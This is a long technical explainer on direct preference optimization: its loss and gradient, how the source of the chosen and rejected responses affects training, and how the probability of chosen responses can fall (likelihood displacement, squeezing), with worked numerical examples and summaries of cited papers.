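# Why direct preference optimization can fail on a model's own outputs: likelihood suppression and source shortcuts

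## How direct preference optimization works and who writes its training pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes language models on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and training raises the model's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a separate reward model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores; DPO needs neither step. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models that still relied on DPO, and says it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

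The model being trained very often wrote one or both responses in a preference pair. Such pairs are easy to produce, and several groups report gains from using them. But training on them can lower the probability of text the model should still produce, and it can also teach the model to distinguish responses by their source instead of their quality. Published results conflict, partly because experiments differ in which response the model wrote and whether the model would still generate that response.

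### Responses as probabilities

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying along the response gives the probability of the whole:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual name for $\pi$, the policy, which comes from reinforcement learning.

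A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny for a response of hundreds of tokens, so people use its logarithm, the sum of the token log-probabilities. Values nearer zero mean likelier text, and an increase of one point multiplies the probability by about 2.7. A 100-token response whose tokens each had probability one half has a log-probability of about −69, and it may still be among the likelier things the model could write. A single unlikely token can lower the sum considerably. For example, a token with a probability of one in a million lowers it by 13.8 points.

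Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a set of given responses by minimising $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, without comparing responses. DPO usually starts from a model trained with SFT. The developer makes two copies of that model. One is the policy, which continues training, and the other is the reference model, which stays frozen as a baseline.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), which introduced the SPIN method, includes a preference pair whose prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The chosen response, from an existing SFT dataset, has a disclaimer about lacking current data and then names buses as historically the most popular choice. The rejected response, generated by the model itself, gives figures of 55% driving, 23% taking public transport, 12% cycling and 10% walking, which may well be invented. The chosen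 response is more honest about the missing data, but it also differs in author and style, and the label does not record which of these differences it reflects.

### The loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, which is to maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ while paying a penalty, scaled by a positive number $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

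$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over all possible responses. But the equation can be solved for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

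The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a judge prefers one response to another at $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference in rewards enters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute from four log-probabilities. With $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response:

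$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the dataset. Each of the two terms in the bracket is an implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier the policy has made that response than it was under the reference model. Regrouping the terms gives the margin,

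$$m=\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r)\big]-\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)\big]$$

which is how far the policy has widened the gap between the two responses since training began. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and a wider margin always lowers it.

Nothing in that expression fixes either log-probability. Only their difference counts, as the following made-up numbers show, with $\beta=0.1$:

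| | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −120 | −80 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy, outcome A | −115 | −85 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Policy, outcome B | −130 | −100 | 10 | 0.313 |

In outcome A, the chosen response has become more likely, as hoped. In outcome B, it has become about 22,000 times less likely than it was, but the loss is the same because the rejected response fell further. Lambert shows this pattern in a real training run of a 1B-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened while the chosen log-probability drifted down. A fall in the probability of chosen responses while the training loss improves is called likelihood displacement. Whether a given pair leads to A or B depends on the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters.

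In the derivation, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further because it takes a larger margin to reach the same loss. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 10 reduces the loss to 0.313, while at $\beta=0.01$ the same loss requires a margin of 100.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where training would end if it reached the minimum of the loss exactly. They assume that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and find

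$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Real training stops well short of this idealised end point, but the formula shows why authorship matters so much. It has no term for quality, which affects the weight only as far as the labels reflect it in the ratio. If one author wrote the chosen responses and another the rejected ones, the ratio compares how likely each author is to write a given response.

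### On-policy and off-policy

A response is on-policy if it is sampled from the current policy given its training prompt, and off-policy otherwise. By this definition, almost no DPO data stays on-policy for long. The original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues samples both responses from the reference model, which is identical to the policy only at the first training step. To reuse public datasets written by other models, they suggested first running SFT on the chosen responses, so that the reference model at least resembles the models that wrote them.

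Online variants collect new data as the policy changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each round draws two responses per prompt from the latest policy, collects a label, and trains on the batch. According to a footnote, such methods are only partly online, since the policy keeps changing while it trains on a batch. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses a similar loop, with a small ranking model, PairRM, as the judge. It samples at temperature 0.7 and cuts off unlikely tokens, so even fresh responses come from a somewhat sharper distribution than the policy's own. It also takes a new reference model at the start of every round, whereas Kim and colleagues keep the original. With a new reference each time, any probability the chosen responses lost in one round is already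 missing from the baseline for the next.

*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that read images, uses a rival definition, which counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability $\epsilon$, whoever wrote it. *P²-DPO* argues that the policy cannot learn responses that the reference model would never produce. That claim is too strong for ordinary language models, which give every string some probability, but the paper is right to separate how likely a response is from who wrote it. The policy may be likely to write another model's bland answer, and unlikely to repeat an answer of its own that it produced under other conditions.

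An own output can go off-policy in at least four ways.

The training pairs can come from an earlier checkpoint, a state of the model saved during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes older checkpoints and models of other families as common sources of standard DPO data, and warns that the policy's text ends up looking nothing like the training pairs.

The prompt used in training can differ from the one that produced the response. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers each question twice, once with a helpful hint and once without. The hinted answer becomes the chosen response and the plain one the rejected response, but the training prompt omits the hint. The model must then raise the probability of text it wrote with help that it no longer has. *G-Zero* acknowledges this concern and discards the half of the pairs where the hint shifted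 the model most. It measures that shift by how much the hint lowers the probability of the plain answer, which only indirectly indicates how unlikely the hinted answer is without the hint. Training can also add context, as in SecAlign++, a defence against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page) discussed in *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026). The chosen responses come from the original model, but DPO trains on them in contexts that contain an injected instruction.

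Some responses in the training pairs have been edited. Pan and colleagues cite work in which a second model polishes the policy's answers before they serve as chosen responses. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) instead creates rejected responses by cutting a segment out of a chosen response and having the model rewrite it, so the result combines text from two sources. Even a light edit can greatly change a response's likelihood under the policy, because a single improbable token can lower it sharply.

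Every fixed dataset matches the model's outputs less well as training changes the model. In SPIN, the model writes all its rejected responses at the start of an iteration and then trains on them. By the end of the iteration, it may hardly ever write such responses.

### Who wrote which side

The chosen and rejected responses can each come from the model being trained or from an external source, which gives four cases. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several such recipes for building pairs for safety training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built pairs on the idea that a quality gap between two responses can teach a model even when both are weak.

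| Chosen | Rejected | Recipe | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | "Self+RM" in Wang and colleagues: several answers from the model, highest-scoring over lowest-scoring | Reward model |
| Own | External | Geng and colleagues: answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in training, over answers by the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Authorship |
| External | Own | SPIN: answers from an SFT dataset over answers the model wrote at the start of the iteration | Authorship |
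| External | External | Geng and colleagues: Qwen 2.5 3B over Qwen 2.5 1.5B, used to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Authorship |

Pairs in which the model wrote both responses are common well beyond safety training. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, pairs the model's two best attempts at each task with its two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs. The least documented pairs are those in which the model's own response is chosen over an external one. Geng and colleagues used such pairs in a controlled experiment on 50,000 prompts, rather than as a full training recipe, and reversed the labels as a check.

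Some datasets fit more than one category in the table. Wang and colleagues pool answers from six models, including the one being trained, and use a reward model to pick the best and the worst, so which model wrote each response changes from pair to pair. Holding one response fixed is a cleaner way to study the other. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) uses verified answers from a teacher model as every chosen response and varies only how the rejected one is produced.

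The phrase "own off-policy outputs" can therefore describe either response in a pair, and the risks differ. If it describes the rejected response, training lowers the probability of text that may already be improbable, and that probability shifts to other responses. If it describes the chosen response, the model might seldom produce that text unaided, and training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely instead of making the chosen one more likely.

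### Two kinds of uniform source

A dataset described as "homogeneous" or "from a single source" can contain either of two nearly opposite kinds of pairs. In a same-source pair, one model writes both responses, and something else, such as a reward model or an answer checker, labels one chosen and the other rejected. In fixed-source pairs, one generator writes every chosen response in the dataset and another writes every rejected one. The chosen and rejected columns then each have a single author, so knowing the author is enough to know the label.

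In both same-source and fixed-source pairs, the responses can come from models other than the policy being trained. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) uses one external dataset of each kind for mathematical reasoning. In the same-source pairs, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both responses and a verifier separated right answers from wrong. In the fixed-source pairs, a 7B model's response was always chosen over a 3B model's. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs is a well-known public example of fixed-source data, in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses and LLaMA-13B wrote the rejected ones.

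Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measured how far these designs differ before any training. In pairs that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote itself, its log-probabilities for the two responses differed by 32 on average. In pairs with one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gap was 226. They labelled the mixed pairs in two ways. When a reward model chose the better response, it chose Gemma's roughly 70% of the time, so authorship predicted the label fairly well. When Gemma's response was always chosen, authorship predicted the label perfectly. The average reward difference between chosen and rejected responses also fell by half, because the reward model had scored Mistral's response higher in the remaining pairs.

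In the G-Zero data, one model writes both responses, so the pairs are same-source, but the hinted answer is always the preferred one. Any trace that the hint leaves in the text therefore predicts the label, just as a second author's style would.

### Three meanings of collapse

Researchers use "collapse" for three largely unrelated failures. One is degenerate text, where the output stops being usable language, for instance by repeating itself. Rafailov and colleagues saw this when they trained models with a cruder objective that lacked DPO's weighting of examples. Another is loss of diversity, where the text stays fluent but the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The penalty for moving away from the reference model exists partly to prevent this.

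The remaining meaning is that the model loses alignment it had before, such as a habit of refusing harmful requests. *Unintentional Unalignment*, the paper that named likelihood displacement, describes a catastrophic form in which probability moves from the chosen responses to responses with the opposite meaning. Such a model can still write clean and varied prose, so checks for repetition or sameness will not catch the problem.

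## What the gradient does to a response labelled rejected

The gradient of the DPO loss has one number per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, which may raise or lower the probability of the chosen response.

### The gradient and its weight

For one pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and its derivative with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The margin contains four log-probabilities, but two of them belong to the frozen reference model and vanish on differentiation. The chain rule then gives a gradient equivalent to the one that Rafailov and colleagues published with the method:

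$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-w\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_\theta(y_r)},\qquad w=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The log of the ratio is the difference between the two log-probabilities. With learning rate $\eta$, a step therefore adds $\eta w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c)$ to the parameters and subtracts $\eta w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r)$. The addition is an SFT step on the chosen response, and the subtraction is an equally weighted SFT step on the rejected response with its sign reversed.

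At the first step every margin is zero, so every pair has weight $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 when $\beta=0.1$. The weight falls to 0.027 at a margin of 10 and to 0.0007 at a margin of 50. If training on other pairs has pushed a pair's margin below zero, its weight rises towards 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues correctly describe the weight as larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response, but the implicit reward measures how much a response's log-probability has changed since the start of training. A pair that the model already ranked correctly by 200 points of log-probability therefore starts with the same weight as one it ranked backwards. The starting weight also doesn't depend on how likely the rejected response is, so DPO initially pushes as hard on a response the model would never write as on one it often writes. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) attribute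 the damage to continued pressure on rejected responses that are already very unlikely. When they trained the small model Pythia-410M with standard DPO, the log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.4 and that of chosen responses by 11.9.

### The derivatives in *3D-Properties*

A popular explanation for the fall of the chosen response looks at how steeply the loss changes with each of the two probabilities. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) gave an early version, concluding that DPO lowers the rejected probability faster than it raises the chosen one, and left the experiments for later. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, worked the argument out in more detail. Write $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the policy's probabilities of the two responses. Then

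$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_c}=-\frac{w}{p_c},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_r}=\frac{w}{p_r},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial p_r}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial p_c}=-\frac{p_c}{p_r}$$

If the chosen response is a thousand times likelier than the rejected one, the loss is a thousand times more sensitive to the rejected probability. Now let $p_r$ approach zero while $p_c$ stays fixed. The weight shrinks in proportion to $p_r^{\beta}$, and with $A=(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r))^{\beta}$ the two derivatives behave like

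$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_c}\approx-A\beta\,p_c^{-\beta-1}\,p_r^{\beta}\to 0,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_r}\approx A\beta\,p_c^{-\beta}\,p_r^{\beta-1}\to\infty$$

The second limit requires $\beta<1$, which is true in the usual settings. If $\beta=0.1$ and the rejected response becomes a million times less likely than it was at the start, the derivative for the chosen response shrinks to 40% of its initial size, and the one for the rejected response grows about 400,000-fold.

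Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops steering the chosen response and ends up just suppressing the rejected one. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) stress the same $1/p_r$ factor and add that the loss falls to its minimum as $p_r$ goes to zero, whatever the value of $p_c$, as long as $p_c$ does not also go to zero. Their contour map of the loss, for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, is lowest along the entire edge where $p_r=0$.

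All of these formulas are correct. They do not yet explain why a chosen response would lose probability.

### With separate logits, the chosen response always rises

The optimiser changes $p_r$ only indirectly, by adjusting the model's parameters. The gradient appears to explode mostly because it is measured per unit of probability, and an extremely unlikely response has almost no probability left to lose. Measured per unit of log-probability, the derivatives are $-w$ for the chosen response and $+w$ for the rejected one, so they are equal in size at every stage of training. Yan and colleagues concede a similar point in an appendix, where they find that the gradients on individual tokens have the same scale for both responses.

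The simplest possible model makes the point sharper. Suppose a prompt has a fixed list of possible responses, and each response $k$ has a score of its own, called a logit, $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising one logit raises that response and lowers all others, since the probabilities must sum to one. The gradient of $\log p_k$ with respect to the logits is

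$$\nabla_z\log p_k=e_k-p$$

where $e_k$ is a list with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ is the list of all probabilities. In the DPO gradient the two copies of $p$ cancel, which leaves $e_c-e_r$. A step of size $a=\eta w$ therefore raises the chosen logit by $a$, lowers the rejected logit by $a$, and touches nothing else. For small $a$ the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log p_c\approx a\,(1-p_c+p_r),\qquad \Delta\log p_r\approx -a\,(1+p_c-p_r)$$

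The first bracket cannot be negative. The result holds for steps of any size too: no logit rises by more than the chosen one, so the chosen response gains on every competitor. With one pair per prompt, its probability goes up at every step, however small $p_r$ has become and however lopsided the derivatives are. (With several pairs per prompt, one chosen response can of course lose ground to another.)

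The formulas also limit the claim that rejected responses fall faster than chosen ones rise. In log-probability, the difference in speed is $2a(p_c-p_r)$, so the rejected response falls faster only when the chosen one is already more likely. For whole responses of hundreds of tokens, the difference is almost zero because both probabilities are close to zero.

The loss permits the chosen probability to fall, as Cho and colleagues' map illustrates, but the gradient lowers it only if something connects the chosen and rejected responses. Yan and colleagues attribute the fall to the many tokens and patterns that the two responses share. This is a separate assumption, and their toy experiments already include it because they use a small neural network with shared parameters.

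### What shared parameters change

In a language model, every parameter affects practically every response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the consequence. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. One small DPO step changes them by

$$\Delta\log p_c\approx\eta w\,\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r\big),\qquad \Delta\log p_r\approx\eta w\,\big(g_c\cdot g_r-\lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

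The inner product $g_c\cdot g_r$ measures how much a parameter change that raises one response's log-probability also raises the other's. If it exceeds $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, the update makes the chosen response less likely. This can happen in a model with only two parameters. Suppose $g_c=(1,0)$ and $g_r=(2,1)$, so the squared lengths are 1 and 5 and the inner product is 2. In units of $\eta w$, the chosen log-probability changes by $1-2=-1$ and the rejected one by $2-5=-3$. The margin widens by 2 even though both responses become less likely.

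To first order, the margin cannot shrink, because its change is proportional to $\lVert g_c-g_r\rVert^2$. That leaves three outcomes: the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls, both fall, or both rise. Both fall when the rejected gradient is long compared with the chosen one and points in roughly the same direction. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, and when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on a dataset of summaries, both log-probabilities fell.

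They also proved that, for one-token responses, the inner product is negative and the chosen token's probability must rise if only the last layer trains and the model starts with $M$ equally likely tokens. Experiments in *Unintentional Unalignment* seem to contradict this. OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B were each trained on a single prompt with one-token responses, and the probability of the chosen response fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When "Sure" was chosen over "Yes", Llama-3-8B's probability for "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39.

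The difference lies in which parameters are trained. A language model computes a vector $h$, its hidden state, from the context. The logit of each token $k$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector $W_k$. Yuan and colleagues hold $h$ fixed in their proof, so each token has its own adjustable numbers, much as in the model with separate logits. When $h$ can also change, DPO moves it in the direction $W_c-W_r$, which changes the logit of every token $k$ in proportion to $W_k\cdot(W_c-W_r)$. For the chosen token this is $\lVert W_c\rVert^2-W_c\cdot W_r$, which is small or even negative if the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors. A third token's logit may then increase more than the chosen token's. The hidden state is thus a parameter shared by all tokens, even with only one prompt and one position to predict.

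### Token by token

Longer responses also share parameters across positions. Yuan and colleagues used such responses in an experiment on the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response was "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected response was the same sentence with "negative" in place of "positive".

The two gradients are equal on the opening words "It has a", because the same tokens follow the same context, so they cancel. At the next word the context is still the same but the tokens differ, so DPO raises "positive" and lowers "negative", as in the model with separate logits.

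From then on the contexts differ. The gradient only pushes "sentiment" up after "It has a positive", which occurs only in the chosen response, and only pushes it down after "It has a negative", which occurs only in the rejected one. If the model kept a separate table of logits for each context, the downward push would not harm the chosen response. But the network computes both sets of logits with the same parameters from nearly the same text, so much of the downward push carries over to the chosen response.

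The pushes also differ in size. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.7 after "negative". The gradient $e_k-p$ pushes its logit up by $1-0.9=0.1$ in the first context and down by $1-0.7=0.3$ in the second, for a step of size 1. If both pushes acted on the same logit, it would fall by 0.2. Yuan and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that the chosen context always makes the shared words more likely. In the chosen response, tokens before the difference keep the same probability, the differing token becomes more likely, and each shared token after it becomes less likely, so a longer shared ending means a larger drop. They took the assumption from earlier work on DPO-Positive, a modified loss. Where the rejected context makes a shared word more likely, that word's probability rises instead.

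Their experiment with GPT-2 small came out as predicted. The chosen log-probability rose when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both continued with "sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". Identical words in the two responses had strongly aligned gradients, while the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions. However, in the two cases with a common ending, the chosen log-probability fell even though the measured inner product never crossed the predicted threshold for a fall. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose, so their condition is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to the point at which it begins.

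*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise derives that the chosen probability can fall when the two responses are similar, and plots a run in which it rises slowly and then declines. However, similar wording is a poor measure of the relevant similarity. In experiments on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, *Unintentional Unalignment* found that a measure based on hidden states predicted which pairs lowered the chosen probability, while the number of edits separating the two responses did not.

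### A downward push on its own

Most real pairs diverge within a few words, so most tokens in a rejected response appear in contexts where no chosen token counteracts the downward push on their probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models this part of DPO as ordinary training of a softmax classifier, but with a negative learning rate.

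Let the model give four possible next tokens, A to D, the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Pushing down token $k$ with a step of size 1 adds $p-e_k$ to the logits: each token's logit goes up by its own probability, and the rejected token's logit also goes down by 1. If A is the rejected token, the logits change by −0.40, +0.30, +0.08 and +0.02. If D is, they change by +0.60, +0.30, +0.08 and −0.98. Applying the softmax again gives the new probabilities:

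| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After rejecting A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| After rejecting D | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Rejecting the most likely token, A, has roughly the desired effect. A loses 16 percentage points, nearly all of which go to B, and the distribution becomes more even. Rejecting the least likely token, D, mostly moves probability from B and C to A, even though neither B nor C was rejected. D loses 1.5 of its 2 points, while A gains almost 9.

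B and C lose probability because their logits rise by less than A's. For small steps, a token other than the rejected one gains probability exactly when its own probability exceeds the threshold $\sum_j p_j^2-p_k$, where $k$ is the rejected token. When D is rejected, the threshold is 0.437, and only A's probability exceeds it. When A is rejected, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. The flow of probability to the output that was already most likely, as when D is rejected, is called the squeezing effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces in full-sized models.

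The push on the rejected token's own logit has size $1-p_k$, which is 0.40 for A and 0.98 for D. Unlikely tokens are pushed harder, but the push never exceeds 1, whereas the derivative with respect to $p_r$ grows without limit. A step of size 1 is far larger than any step in real training, where the weight $w$ starts at 0.05 and the learning rate shrinks the step much further. But real runs take thousands of small steps, and the weight depends on the margin of the whole pair, so training can keep pushing a token's logit down long after its probability has become negligible.

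If B is chosen and D is rejected in the same context, the two copies of $p$ cancel and the probabilities become 0.40, 0.54, 0.05 and 0.005. D ends up about as unlikely as before, but this time the most likely token loses a third of its probability. Squeezing therefore occurs mainly in text that only the rejected response contains.

### When the pushes cancel on average

In the four-token example, rejecting A lowered A and rejecting D raised it. If the model itself produces the rejected tokens, it produces A 60% of the time and something else 40% of the time. The logit of A changes by −0.40 in the first case and by +0.60 in the second, and $0.6\times(-0.40)+0.4\times 0.60=0$. The same cancellation happens for every token, and for whole responses in any model with any parameters:

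$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one. Applied to DPO, the result means that rejected responses contribute nothing to the average gradient at the first step if the current model writes them independently of the chosen ones. The weight is $\beta/2$ for every pair at that step, so it factors out of the average, leaving the SFT gradient on the chosen responses. This is a special case of a wider theorem on when DPO reduces to SFT. Individual rejected responses still move the model, but their effects are noise with mean zero.

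SPIN satisfies these conditions when an iteration begins. This gives a precise reason for the remark in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that SPIN's on-policy rejected responses soften the squeezing effect. But the protection does not last through the iteration, because the model changes while the stored responses stay the same.

If rejected tokens come from a distribution $q$ and the model's current distribution is $p$, the average push on the logits is $p-q$, which is zero when the two agree. If the model drifts from its original probabilities to 0.69 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.005 for D, while the stored rejected tokens still follow the original ones, the average push becomes about +0.09 on A, −0.05 on B, −0.03 on C and −0.015 on D, so the old samples push the model further in the direction it has already moved.

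The chosen responses do not slow the process either. SFT on tokens from a distribution $q_c$ pushes the logits by $q_c-p$, where $p$ is the model's own distribution, so the push vanishes once the model matches the data. Rejected tokens from a distribution $q$ add a push of $p-q$. The sum is $q_c-q$, which does not depend on $p$, so with separate logits only the shrinking weight slows the process.

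If the reference model stays the original one, fresh responses restore the cancellation only partly. Margins are then no longer zero, and the weight is larger for rejected responses that training has made more likely than they were under the reference model. For small margins, the remaining push is $\beta^2/4$ times a step that reduces the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. This pulls the policy mildly back towards the original model, which is very different from squeezing. Taking a new reference model each round resets every weight to $\beta/2$.

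Sampling settings can also break the identity. At temperature 0.7, the model would produce A to D with probabilities of about 0.70, 0.26, 0.04 and 0.005. Rejecting these samples pushes A down by 0.10 on average and the other three up slightly, which flattens the distribution. Filtering can break the identity too, as in G-Zero, which discards pairs using a criterion that depends on the rejected answers.

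The cancellation also fails, by design, when a judge compares two of the model's responses and rejects the worse one, because the rejected response is then no longer a fair sample from the model. Suppose the model produces A with probability 0.60 and the judge ranks A below everything else. Of two independent draws, the rejected one is A 84% of the time and the chosen one is A 36% of the time. The rejected side pushes the logit of A by $0.60-0.84=-0.24$ on average, and the chosen side pushes it by $0.36-0.60=-0.24$. In every same-source pair of this kind, half of the expected first step comes from pushing rejected responses down. This push reflects the judge's preferences and would average zero if the judge labelled at random. It still applies to text the model was likely to write, at least until training has gone through the same pairs a few times.

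*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a stronger claim, that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of chosen responses because the expected log-ratio between the policy and the reference model amounts to a KL divergence, which has a fixed sign. For new responses sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is indeed $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative once the policy has changed at all. But if both responses in each pair are sampled this way, the average covers chosen and rejected responses together, so the log-probability of the chosen ones can still rise if that of the rejected ones falls by more.

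## Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, something else becomes more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* defines likelihood displacement by comparing the policy before training, $\pi_{\text{init}}$, with the policy after it, $\pi_{\text{fin}}$. If training has lowered the loss on a dataset $D$, displacement has occurred when

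$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D}\log\pi_{\text{fin}}(y_c\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D}\log\pi_{\text{init}}(y_c\mid x)$$

The same inequality without the averages defines displacement for a single pair, so displacement can occur in some pairs even when the average over the dataset rises. The definition does not involve the rejected response, and the chosen response often remains more likely than the rejected one after displacement.

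Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain probability. It is benign if they are as good as the chosen response, such as rewordings of the same answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Telling which has happened requires looking at the responses that gained, because it can't be determined from the log-probabilities of the training pairs. Almost any displacement on a mathematics problem is catastrophic because the problem has few correct answers, and *Unintentional Unalignment* interprets earlier reports of DPO lowering mathematics scores in this way. Harmful requests can be refused in many acceptable ways, yet the same paper describes models that began to comply with them after training mostly on pairs in which both responses were refusals.

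### One prompt and one token

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or the SFT stage that usually precedes DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* removed most of these factors by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement related to whether ends justify means and asked whether the model would say it. A short SFT stage first taught the models to answer with words such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never". Each model then trained for 100 DPO steps on a single prompt with $\beta=0.1$. The researchers ran each combination ten times with different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose. They chose the tokens themselves, so neither response in the pair was the model's own output.

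In the table, ␣ marks a leading space, which makes a different token. Gains are averages, measured from the start of DPO.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Biggest gain by step 5 | Biggest gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Yes, +0.87 | ␣Yes, +0.60 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, +0.40 | ␣No, +0.44 |
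| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes, +0.88 | Yes, +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No, +0.82 | No, +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes, +0.53 | ␣yes, +0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure, +0.79 | Sure, +0.86 |

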